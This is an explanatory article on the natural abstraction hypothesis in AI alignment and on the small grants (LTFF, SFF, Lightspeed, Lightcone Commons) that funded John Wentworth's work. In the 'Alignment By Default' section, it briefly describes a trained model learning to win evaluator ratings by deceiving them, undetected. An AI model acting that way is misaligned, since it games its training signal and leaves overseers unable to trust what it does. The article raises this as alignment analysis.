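# Natural-Abstraction Research and the Small Grants That Paid for It

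## The natural abstraction hypothesis and why alignment researchers wanted it tested

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a small number of high-level summaries capture most of what anyone could usefully predict about the physical world. These summaries are largely the concepts humans already have, such as "tree", "car" and "temperature", and the hypothesis predicts that many other kinds of mind, including trained neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth has done most of the work on it since 2019. He is an independent researcher, supported by grants or savings rather than a post at a university, company or institute, and short grants have paid for much of his work.

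The hypothesis mainly interests people who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some of the field's plans become much easier if the hypothesis is true, and a few of them work only if it is true.

### Information that matters far away

To abstract is to throw away information and keep the part that still allows good predictions. A full description of a box of gas, for example, would list the position and velocity of every particle, and an ordinary box holds something like 10^23 of them. But an engineer can calculate the pressure P from just the volume V, the temperature T and the amount of gas n, using the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where R is a constant.

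So little suffices because everything else soon becomes unpredictable. If the particles behave like billiard balls, a tiny error in the angle of one ball grows with every collision, so an observer whose first measurements were even slightly imprecise soon can't tell where any particular ball is. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the size of the box, so those quantities stay predictable, and they are the ones in the gas law.

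Wentworth generalised this in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Call the system X and let f(X) be some summary of it. The summary is a good abstraction if, for anything Y that is far away from X,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

In words, once an observer knows the summary, the other details of X do not improve any prediction about things far away, because noise in whatever lies between X and Y wipes those details out. "Far away" can mean distance in space, time or a chain of causes. A resistor contains a huge number of jostling molecules, but a capacitor at the other end of the board responds only to the resistor's voltage and current, which Ohm's law relates.

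The hypothesis also needs the summaries to be *low-dimensional*, meaning that a few numbers are enough to describe them. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth held up a water bottle and explained that six numbers fix the position and orientation of a solid object, and the lid adds a few more. The host, Daniel Filan, raised the difficult case of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside, so that what matters far away depends on the direction one walks. Wentworth accepted this. The *Simpsons* broadcast is then an abstraction only within the cone its antenna covers.

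Few real abstractions are exact. A chip designer, for example, treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong answer.

### Three claims that can come apart

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
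- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts humans use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability is the least controversial part of the hypothesis. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long outside review of Wentworth's work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan call some version of it uncontentious. It is hard to see how science could work if it were false. For example, an experimenter can make a sled run down a slope at a repeatable speed by controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions.

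But abstractability could hold even if human-compatibility fails. The concept of justice may come more from human social instincts, and the accidents of evolution that produced them, than from any tidy structure in the world. The concept of a tree probably depends less on those instincts. This is a concern for alignment because the concepts people most want a machine to share seem more like justice than like trees.

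Human-compatibility could also hold without convergence. Humans might use summaries that reflect real structure in the world, while a machine with different senses or far more computing power settles on others. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that a system whose sensors do not register colour will never form the concept "blue", and that a determined engineer could probably prevent a system from forming any other concept in a similar way. One reply is that the hypothesis concerns what a mind would learn once it had the relevant data. A person who has never seen snow, for example, lacks the concept but picks it up within minutes of the first snowfall. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis, which then covers only minds with sufficiently similar observations.

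Convergence could be true without being useful. Powerful AI systems might all divide the world into the same concepts, but ones that no human shares. They might also agree with humans for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. A network that learns to predict English captions for photographs has to learn English categories, even if those categories are arbitrary conventions. Agreement between a person and a model trained on most of the internet is therefore weaker evidence for abstractability than it first appears.

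The main argument for convergence is that different agents need much of the same information. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction have large, predictable effects. The same would be true for almost any creature or machine with almost any purpose involving the cat. Wentworth adds an argument from language. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. He estimates that there are roughly 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with a very short list of candidates, which could be the natural abstractions. This is evidence only about humans, who have nearly identical brains,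 and does not show that a machine starts with the same list.

Jenner and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis needs natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, an assumption the three-way split leaves implicit. A concept is usable as a target only if it is distinct from its neighbours. One mind might track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature separately, while another might track only some weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally natural, there would be a continuum of slightly different concepts, and "the same concept" would mean little. When the review appeared, no theorem showed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete.

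### What it means to find a concept in a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into successive layers of numbers called activations. The pattern of these activations is the network's internal *representation* of the input. Finding a concept such as "tree" in the network means finding a simple feature of that pattern that reliably tracks whether the photograph contains a tree. The feature could be the activation of one neuron or a weighted combination of several neurons' activations (a "direction"). These features form during training and are not written in by hand.

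### The hoped-for payoff

People care about other people, trees, windows and music. Hardly anyone cares about the quantum field fluctuations that windows are ultimately made of. Anyone who wants to give a machine a goal that matters to humans therefore has to specify it in terms of high-level things, which nobody knows how to define precisely starting from physics. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, a capable model will already contain something close to the human concepts of these things, so researchers will only have to find and use those concepts, not define them.

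Wentworth's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's best-known pessimists, shows how much a researcher's outlook can depend on whether the hypothesis is true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts fundamentally alien to humans, at least where it matters. He added that if he made this change to his own views and followed through the consequences, he would more or less agree with Yudkowsky.

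### "Alignment By Default"

Wentworth set out the most optimistic use of the idea in August 2020, in *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether AI could turn out aligned if companies kept training larger networks on more data, with no special effort to align them.

1. Imagine a perfect simulation of some humans, molecule by molecule. It would contain everything there is to know about their values, because it would predict everything they do. But nobody could point to the part of the simulation that *is* their values. Predictive power does not supply the pointer.
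2. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet researchers who look inside real networks trained only for prediction do find trees, often in a single neuron or direction.
3. The difference is capacity. A molecular simulation passes all the details along. A real network cannot, so it has to work with summaries, and "tree" is the summary that remains useful at a distance.
4. "Human" is a natural abstraction in the same way. Humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans should include their values as one of its parts. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%.
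5. Developers now train such a system further, on data about what people want. The data are only a proxy, for example the ratings of paid evaluators. Since a representation of human values is already there, the easiest way for training to improve the score may be to hook behaviour up to it.
6. People then use the resulting AI to help align its successors.

Wentworth gave the fifth step a 10–20% chance, assuming the fourth had worked, and the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The numbers are consistent with one another (70% of 10–20% is 7–14%), though they are one person's guesses. By these estimates, the harder part was getting training to latch onto the representation, which he expected to be there more often than not.

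A model can represent human values very well and use that knowledge only for prediction, without being motivated by those values. Further training would give it that motivation only by luck. The data must be good enough to favour human values over most alternatives, yet too noisy for the system to learn how evaluators assign ratings. If it does learn that, behaviour that looks good to evaluators scores higher, even when it deceives them. Wentworth conceded that there might be no amount of information that meets both conditions, and that nothing in the scenario would detect deception.

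Human values are also a harder case than trees, and step 4 relies heavily on the analogy with branching patterns. As a fallback, Jenner and colleagues suggest that even if values are not natural abstractions, many of the things people value could be, and that a model that represented those things simply would at least be easier to inspect.

### Pointing the search at a concept

Two years later Wentworth proposed to close the gap deliberately. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022) supposes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has developed very good tools. It makes two further assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept for a suitable target such as "what the user intends". The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the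 AI, a process that takes a goal, looks for actions that would achieve it, and works just as well when someone swaps in a different goal. A route planner is retargetable in this sense, since it can plan a trip to any address.

The engineers then locate the concept and the search, and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. They don't have to rely on training to instil the right motivation. This removes the *inner* alignment problem, which is getting a system to adopt the goal its designers chose, but leaves the *outer* alignment problem, which is choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal terms than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

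A model can represent a concept without pursuing it, and if the model has no separable search process, there is nothing to redirect towards that concept. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic doubted that trained systems would contain such a process, because search takes more computation than rules of thumb and training rewards efficiency. A model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans, so it depends mostly on its method for coming up with a handful of good ones, and that method may be specific to its old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose finely tuned evaluation of winning positions would become useless if its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has.

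Wentworth answered that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance helps a maze-solver whichever exit it is heading for. As a human example, he cited a colleague who, within a couple of years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. The first critic came to accept that a trained system *could* have the architecture Wentworth described, but still expected real ones to rely more on specialised habits. Confirming the natural abstraction hypothesis would not settle this disagreement about how intelligence works, and retargeting requires both assumptions.

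### From embedded agency to a testable hypothesis

Wentworth came to this work in 2019 through *embedded agency* rather than neural networks. Embedded agency is a set of problems that MIRI researchers had posed about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is inside it, so the agent's model of the world has to be much smaller than the world itself.

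In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth claimed that these problems "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". A map smaller than its territory must leave things out. A street map of New York omits potholes, power lines and the fronts of buildings, but still answers questions about distance and routes. So a theory of embedded agents first needs to explain which questions a small map can answer about which territories. Harder cases, where the map is part of the territory, would come later. For example, when a traffic app sends drivers to an empty road, they soon fill it and make the app's prediction wrong. Wentworth's intuition, which he did not try to prove, was that a good theory of ordinary maps would show how to handle such loops. A commenter warned that setting self-reference aside allows many tempting simplifications that may fail once it is brought back.

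Jenner and colleagues later questioned whether abstraction had to come first. They noted that probability theory formally rests on measure theory, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. They still thought abstraction was worth studying, and strongly agreed that how much AI systems and humans share concepts is a crucial factor in how hard alignment will be.

Between 2019 and 2021 the question changed from what a simplified model of the world can do to whether different agents arrive at the same one, which can be tested. Wentworth stated the claim under its present name in 2021 and called it mainly empirical. He planned to compute the abstractions in simulated systems and then look for them in networks trained on those systems. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports many individual researchers, funded him to work on this for at least six months.

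## How small grants to independent researchers are decided

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid Wentworth $35,000 for this work in April 2021. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. The LTFF relied largely on managers who made grants part-time alongside jobs in AI safety or similar work.

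Independent researchers could also apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds mainly with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and in 2023 to Lightspeed Grants. One enthusiastic evaluator with a large enough budget could be enough to fund an unusual idea at SFF or Lightspeed, whereas a manager at the LTFF had to win over colleagues.

### From application to payment at the LTFF

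The LTFF rejected some applications without a full evaluation. It assigned each of the others to a manager to investigate, often one who had handled similar requests. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022. It gives an acceptance rate of 50.0% excluding the early rejections and 37.4% including them, which implies that about one application in four never got a full evaluation.

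The next step depended on the manager. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the manager Adam Gleave explained how he assessed David Krueger's request for money for a new lab at Cambridge. He looked through a list of prospective students and asked a current student whether computing power was really in short supply. References carry more weight when the manager can't judge the work directly, which is a problem with mathematical research. Oliver Habryka, another manager, evaluated a $100,000 grant for Vanessa Kosoy's "learning-theoretic" agenda, a dense mathematical approach to alignment. He had engaged little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied mainly on good references and her contributions to other discussions online.

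Managers seldom wrote out explicit estimates of costs and benefits. One guessed that they did so for 5–20% of grants. Another usually compared a request with a grant that was only just worth making. If the request cost three times as much, he asked whether three such grants would do more good than the request.

As a rule of thumb, the fund offered new and unproven grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 would get about $105,000 a year. Habryka reasoned that much lower pay would push talented people into industry jobs, while higher pay would attract people who expected little supervision and hoped to get away with making little visible progress.

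Other managers then scored the proposal, and the fund compared their scores with a threshold that rose when money was short. Four of the six managers gave Wentworth's 2021 grant the maximum score, the fifth gave it a lower score, and the sixth did not score it.

A manager with ties to an applicant could step aside. Evan Hubinger, for example, took no part in the vote or the final discussion on a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, whom he was mentoring for about an hour a week. But Gleave counted the mentorship as a reason to make the grant, since it gave Shimi some accountability. Hubinger's judgement of Shimi therefore still had some influence on the result.

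Approval did not guarantee payment. Over the sixteen months to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million in grants but paid out $12.16 million. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that a $572,000 award for a forecasting tournament had shrunk to $200,000 because another donor covered the rest. They later added that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had not taken $10,000 for a competition.

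Grantees who wanted privacy had several options. The fund could publish the amount and purpose of a grant but withhold the name, as it did for two grants in the May 2021 report. It could also refer the applicant to a private donor who had no need to report anything, and it referred two requests worth $120,000 in the same period. From mid-2021 any grantee could decline a public report. In the period that the April 2023 report covers, 52 grantees did so, and they received $1.41 million in total. This is about 12% of the money paid, and outsiders have little information for judging how well the fund spent it.

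In 2021 the fund also switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications. Managers have to decide on each application as it arrives instead of comparing all those in a round and picking the best. To do this, they need a consistent standard for funding and some guess about what will arrive later.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median response time was 29 days, but some applicants waited far longer. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023, just as money became scarce. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and it paused roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its funding threshold. One person who had applied at the end of April reported sending two emails over four months without getting an answer, and a manager apologised.

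### Lightspeed and the promise of a fast answer

Habryka also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where much of Wentworth's work appears. He had made grants for the LTFF and SFF for more than five years when he launched Lightspeed in June 2023. He thought existing funders asked for needlessly complicated applications and took months to reply. He also complained of "donor chicken", where each donor waits to see whether another will pay first while the applicant waits.

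Lightspeed Grants took requests for $5,000 to $5 million, on a form meant to take only one or two hours. Individuals could apply without a charity's backing. Habryka offered weekly video calls where nervous applicants could fill in the form and ask questions. Applications closed on 6 July, and he planned to answer everyone within 60 days. About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone and the funders had chosen them for their general reasoning ability and their networks, which included applicants and referees.

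Applicants who could not wait 60 days could opt into a *venture grant* and get a response within 14 days. SFF already had a *speculation grants* programme, whose members each have a personal budget and can make grants immediately, without anyone else's agreement. Lightspeed let those members spend their budgets on its applicants. The evaluators would later judge how much value each venture grant had produced, and raise or lower the member's budget accordingly.

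A speculation grant works partly as an advance. The applicant gets the difference if the main round later recommends more than the speculation grant, and keeps the original grant if it recommends less. In SFF's second round of 2023, for example, the Topos Institute had a $70,000 speculation grant and was still due the full amount even though the main process recommended only $4,000.

Habryka said afterwards that every applicant for a fast grant heard back within two weeks, and that the main decisions came at the deadline or a week or two after it. One commenter remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, but thought Lightspeed had kept people well informed and was "still pretty quick overall".

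### How the S-process turns opinions into money

SFF and Lightspeed both used the S-process. Each evaluator gives each applicant a *marginal value function*, which states how valuable another dollar would be at different levels of funding. That value usually falls as the applicant gets more, because the first $40,000 may pay for a researcher's rent and the next $40,000 for a nicer office. Funders decide how much money each evaluator may allocate, and an algorithm then combines the evaluators' choices.

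In this invented example, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have a budget of $60,000. The applicants are a training course, a podcast and a theorist with a strange idea. The numbers are each evaluator's estimates of how much good a dollar would do, in arbitrary units.

| Applicant | Money | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | First $40,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Training course | Next $40,000 | 7 | 6 |
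| Podcast | Up to $40,000 | 8 | 5 |
| Theorist | Up to $40,000 | 0 | 10 |

The 2023 Lightspeed algorithm would work through it like this:

1. Each evaluator spends as if alone. Ana gives $40,000 to the course and $20,000 to the podcast. Ben gives $40,000 to the theorist and $20,000 to the course.
2. Both have now paid for the first $20,000 of the course. They split that cost, so each gets $10,000 back.
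3. Each spends the refund on their own next priority. Ana puts $10,000 into the podcast. Ben puts $10,000 into the course, without regard to what Ana has done.
4. Ana had already covered that part of the course too, so they split the cost again and each gets $5,000 back. The next refunds are $2,500, then $1,250, and so on towards zero.

Ana's refunds add up to $20,000 (10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 + ...), and so do Ben's. The course, the podcast and the theorist each end up with $40,000.

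If the scores were averaged, the theorist would get 5, below the 6.5 of both the podcast and the second part of the course. The course would then receive $80,000, the podcast $40,000 and the theorist nothing. In the S-process, Ana's zero means only that none of her own allocation goes to the theorist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this as deliberate, saying that the system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

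Ben cannot get the theorist more money by exaggerating, because multiplying all his scores by ten would not change his order of priorities or his $60,000. But his influence depends on how much the funders trust him. If they had given him $20,000 of the $120,000, the theorist would have received only $20,000.

In real rounds, SFF's evaluators, called Recommenders, also meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers, so Ana could try to change Ben's mind. In the 2023 round, the funders could also adjust the final amounts. SFF's algorithm differs slightly from Lightspeed's in that it takes turns between Recommenders, distributing some of each one's money at a time.

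The refund rule also deals with donor chicken, where each donor holds back in the hope that another will pay. Ana gets half her money back on anything she and Ben both fund, so she has no need to wait for him to fund the course.

### Too many requests for the money

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling about $150 million at applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. Habryka thought $15–20 million of this would have met the bar he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and that with more time he could have found another $5–10 million of similar quality. He expected to distribute $5–10 million.

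The final total was $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which published Lightspeed's grants alongside its own. This is about 6% of the default requests and between half and two-thirds of what Habryka had judged worth funding. Not all of the money went to projects he favoured, because other evaluators had their own allocations. The fund's table lists more than 90 recipients, with amounts from $1,000 to $493,000. A few of these sums duplicated speculation grants the recipients already had.

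Lightspeed's money came in two tranches, and the second changed the outcome for some applicants. A project listed as "Carey AI Safety Research" had nothing in the first tranche and $191,000 by the end. Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed reversed some rejections because extra money had arrived. Those rejections had reflected the size of the budget as well as the quality of the proposals.

His remark about having more time also matters, because an evaluator who spent just ten minutes on each of 600 requests would need 100 hours. Under those conditions, a project whose value takes several hours to understand is at a disadvantage unless one of the evaluators already knows the subject.

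### The same people and the same money

An applicant rejected by one funder would naturally try another. But these funders were not very separate.

Habryka was a manager at the LTFF throughout this period, ran Lightspeed, evaluated its applications and had made grants for SFF. Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF in 2023. He had also given the LTFF $675,000 through SFF in 2021. In 2023, SFF recommended a further $564,000 of his money for the LTFF, and Lightspeed recommended $197,659. Lightspeed therefore recommended a grant to a fund that Habryka helped manage. SFF also recommended $410,000 for Lightcone. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and employed the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal.

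The funders also sometimes coordinated on individual grants. The LTFF agreed to pay Krueger's lab $200,000, on the understanding that the first $120,000 of anything SFF awarded him would go back to the LTFF. This kind of arrangement avoids paying twice for the same thing, but it also means that a second grant can give the applicant less extra money than its size suggests.

Applying to a second funder helps an applicant more if that funder decides independently of the first. As a rough example, suppose the applicant has a 37% chance at each, close to the LTFF's overall acceptance rate. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. If the second always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 37%.

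Grant programs' decisions were partly independent of one another, and those of Lightspeed and SFF were probably more independent than their shared funder suggests. None of the Lightspeed evaluators took part in SFF's rounds immediately before or after the launch, and Habryka told applicants that applying to both made a large difference. SFF did use Lightspeed's grant amounts as an input, but only to avoid giving anyone too much. The S-process also gives applicants several chances within a single round, because its five evaluators can disagree and any one of them might be enthusiastic about a project.

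An applicant who went from the LTFF to Lightspeed got a weaker second opinion, since Habryka was involved in both. All these funders also drew on a small field where people know one another, so two evaluators who have never discussed an applicant may still have asked the same referee. A researcher without contacts in the field benefits less from having several funders to approach. If Tallinn cut his giving, several of these funders would have less money at the same time.

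### Where the programmes stand in October 2026

Lightspeed gave away nearly $10 million but ran only once. Habryka blamed this partly on a lack of money for running costs. The round had required $20,000 for each of five evaluators and about eight months of Lightcone staff time, and he estimated that continuing would cost around $500,000 a year. Lightcone was also dealing with a lawsuit from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange.

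He returned to the idea in July 2026 with Lightcone Commons, a platform that also uses the S-process, with a round planned every three months. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was listed for about $5 million. The platform takes a 3% fee, and evaluators get 2% of the money they direct.

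The rule for splitting costs has changed since 2023. Evaluators who want to fund the same project now split its cost in proportion to their budgets, so one with $90,000 to allocate pays three times as much as one with $30,000. Nobody can veto a grant. This could matter for research on natural abstractions, because Yudkowsky is one of the evaluators, and Wentworth guesses that he basically rejects the hypothesis.

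The platform calls its version of speculation grants "direct grants", though Habryka expected few in the first round. Most applicants to that round will have waited at least two months. One commenter thought this was slow for a new funder. Habryka replied that the fixed deadline applied only to the first round and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

The LTFF is closing. In August 2026, its managers announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back. Caleb Parikh, its head, wrote that other funders had entered the field and that he and his colleagues had other valuable things to do. He also mentioned legal friction. Some kinds of grants, including those to individuals, took disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds.

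The fund had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $2.8 million of that will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and the managers say they can spend it without significantly lowering their standards. The fund is still considering pending applications, but it has no continuing budget beyond this. Over its lifetime it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

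The other $0.9 million is a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds says the new fund will always be open to applications, usually make grants below $150,000 and publish quarterly reports, but has not yet committed to a response time. Individuals can apply, but the fund's main rationale is that the field lacks new organisations, and it wants to pay for early-stage projects. Someone asking for a fifth year of salary to work alone on the same theory might not fit that description.

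The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is still running S-process rounds. Its 2026 programme includes a fairness track with three Recommenders and a budget of $2–4 million (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*), and a similar track on freedom. By default, applicants need a speculation grant before they can enter the main round, but a Recommender can admit them without one.

For an independent researcher, the main change is that the LTFF's small panel is gone and the S-process has spread. An application is now likely to reach more evaluators, but many of them are familiar from other funds. Habryka and Parikh both evaluate for Lightcone Commons, and Parikh also advises the Transformative AI Fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, another evaluator, has taken part in SFF four times. Lightcone's staff rate every application before the evaluators read it.

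Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closure announcement welcomed this but thought the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who receives the grants. In a field this small, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

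## The grants that supported natural-abstraction work since 2019

Since 2019, funders have awarded or recommended at least five grants to John Wentworth, totaling $553,000. An outside listing of grants includes a sixth, for $200,000 in 2023, which the LTFF's published reports do not confirm. That grant would bring his total to $753,000. Grants to two people who have worked with him, Aysajan Eziz and David Lorell, total another $275,000.

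From the second grant on, the public explanations got shorter as the amounts grew. Habryka (2019) explained the first grant in one short paragraph. Evan Hubinger wrote four paragraphs about the second, which was for $35,000, in the LTFF's May 2021 report, and a few sentences about the third in a report on late 2021 by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The fourth and fifth, the two largest confirmed grants, totaled $438,000 and came with no published reasons. The fourth has one line in a table in the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, and the fifth is an entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

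| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Per month | Stated purpose | Funder | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Wentworth | $30,000 | Not stated | Unknown | Theory of abstraction for embedded agency | LTFF | Habryka |
| April 2021 | Wentworth | $35,000 | At least six months | At most $5,833 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | LTFF | Long-Term Future Fund |
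| Late 2021 | Wentworth | $50,000 | Six months | $8,333 | General research | Private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Bergal and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | Eziz | $45,000 | Nine months | $5,000 | Apprenticeship with Wentworth | LTFF | Bergal and colleagues |
| September 2022 | Wentworth | $180,000 | One year | $15,000 | Applications of natural abstraction | LTFF | Bergal and colleagues |
| 2023 | Wentworth | $200,000 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unconfirmed | LTFF (unconfirmed) | Outside listing only |
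| 2025 | Wentworth | $258,000 | Not stated | Unknown | General support of his research | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Lorell | $230,000 | Not stated | Unknown | General support of his research | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Of the confirmed $828,000 for the three men, $488,000 (about 59%) came from Tallinn in 2025. Another $290,000 came from four LTFF grants.

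### Pay

The early grants were small. The first two were paid out more than sixteen months apart, so if Wentworth had lived only on the first $30,000 until the second arrived, he would have had less than $1,900 a month. By September 2022 his stipend had reached $15,000 a month, more than two and a half times the most the 2021 grant could have paid him a month.

This was high by the LTFF's standards. In the same month, according to Bergal and colleagues, the fund awarded Brian Porter $60,000 for a year of research and retraining, and an anonymous researcher $80,000 for a year of full-time alignment work. It sometimes gave more to people with a track record. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, whom it had funded several times before.

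The fund's rule of thumb was to pay 70% of an industry salary, so $180,000 corresponds to a job paying about $257,000. Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more, because they pay for things an employer would normally cover, such as health insurance and payroll taxes. With a 30% supplement, the stipend corresponds to an industry salary of about $198,000. The fund did not explain how it arrived at Wentworth's figure, so these are only comparisons.

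### The first grant and its references

In 2019 Wentworth proposed to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency and test it against real-world systems so that he would find errors quickly. Habryka based the grant mostly on other researchers' opinions of Wentworth and little on the theory itself. Wentworth had just attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where he suggested research directions that excited MIRI researchers, and several alignment researchers gave him strong testimonials. Habryka said one of the main reasons for the grant was that Wentworth was posting frequently on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and that several top researchers had responded in detail.

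The fund relied on references for other grants in that round too. It gave Daniel Demski the same amount for independent research on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. He had also attended MIRI's summer programmes, and the people he worked with there had praised him. Joe Collman got $10,000 to study AI safety, mostly because of referrals and testimonials. Habryka said the fund had been too busy to write its usual detailed reports and that he planned to add more of his reasoning within weeks.

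Wentworth had not yet built the theory, so Habryka had little else to judge. Unlike private testimonials, the forum discussions also let anyone see what the praise was for.

### Hubinger's case for the 2021 grant

By 2021 Wentworth was asking for money to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Hubinger found the project exciting. *Alignment By Default* was his favourite of Wentworth's posts, and he thought understanding abstraction would help researchers work out what happens inside trained models. He also thought the question of whether AI might turn out aligned with no special effort was highly relevant to the field's strategy.

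But he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his view of that scenario much. He gave no reason, though Wentworth's own estimates suggest one. Even if the tests had made it certain that predictive systems contain a simple representation of human values, the chance of the whole scenario would have risen only from 7–14% to 10–20%, because further training would still probably fail to make use of that representation. Strong evidence that no such representation exists would have mattered more, because the scenario depends on one, but a few months of developing tools was unlikely to produce such evidence.

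Hubinger would have supported the grant even if the project had not excited him. He wanted to give researchers who had already done good work "a sort of tenure", so they would feel comfortable pursuing ideas that others found unpromising. He made the same argument elsewhere in the May 2021 report for a $3,273 grant to David Reber, who wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and others had designed on paper. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, but he trusted Cohen's track record, and he trusted Reber too because the two would be working together.

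University tenure usually follows years of review and lasts until retirement, whereas Hubinger's version gave Wentworth a few months of money, after which he had to apply again. This approach makes most sense where grantmakers can't tell which ideas will work, as is often the case in theoretical research, and where a researcher might otherwise choose safe projects to please them. The drawback is that a grant made on this basis is weak evidence that the funder believes in the project, so Wentworth's later grants don't establish that his funders favoured the natural abstraction hypothesis.

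Other managers were warier of long-term independent research. Adam Gleave set a fairly high bar for it because he thought few people were productive in isolation. Daniel Eth supported a third grant to the forecasting researcher Tegan McCaslin, but warned that people working alone can drift from what their field needs and get too little feedback. He also thought good work by independent researchers could go unnoticed, and suggested that McCaslin post more of her unfinished work. Wentworth was already posting a lot of his, which probably made him a safer choice than most people working alone.

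Hubinger's last argument was the *outside view*, which judges a project by the researcher's track record and other people's opinions, not its content. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work, and that MIRI researchers were good judges of agent foundations. Garrabrant and Demski knew the subject, since they had written MIRI's main account of the embedded agency problems that Wentworth started from. But all three men worked at MIRI, whose researchers had also supplied some of the enthusiasm behind the 2019 grant. Because they were colleagues who discussed the same ideas, their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been, and Hubinger was himself the evaluator.

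The four maximum scores show that Wentworth had wide support inside the fund. But only Hubinger published his reasons, so it is unclear whether each of the others was impressed by the hypothesis or by Wentworth.

### From a test to general support

Wentworth's next grant paid for six months of "general research" and did not commit him to testing anything. Hubinger was happy with this because he thought Wentworth was experienced enough to choose his own problems.

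The LTFF is part of a charity, and its managers worried that Wentworth's open-ended research might include work a charity could not legally fund, so they recommended the grant to a private funder. They did the same with a $60,000 grant for Peter Hartree to spend six months on independent study, because it can be hard to prove that such study benefits the public. Bergal and colleagues expected the fund to make grants like Wentworth's itself in future.

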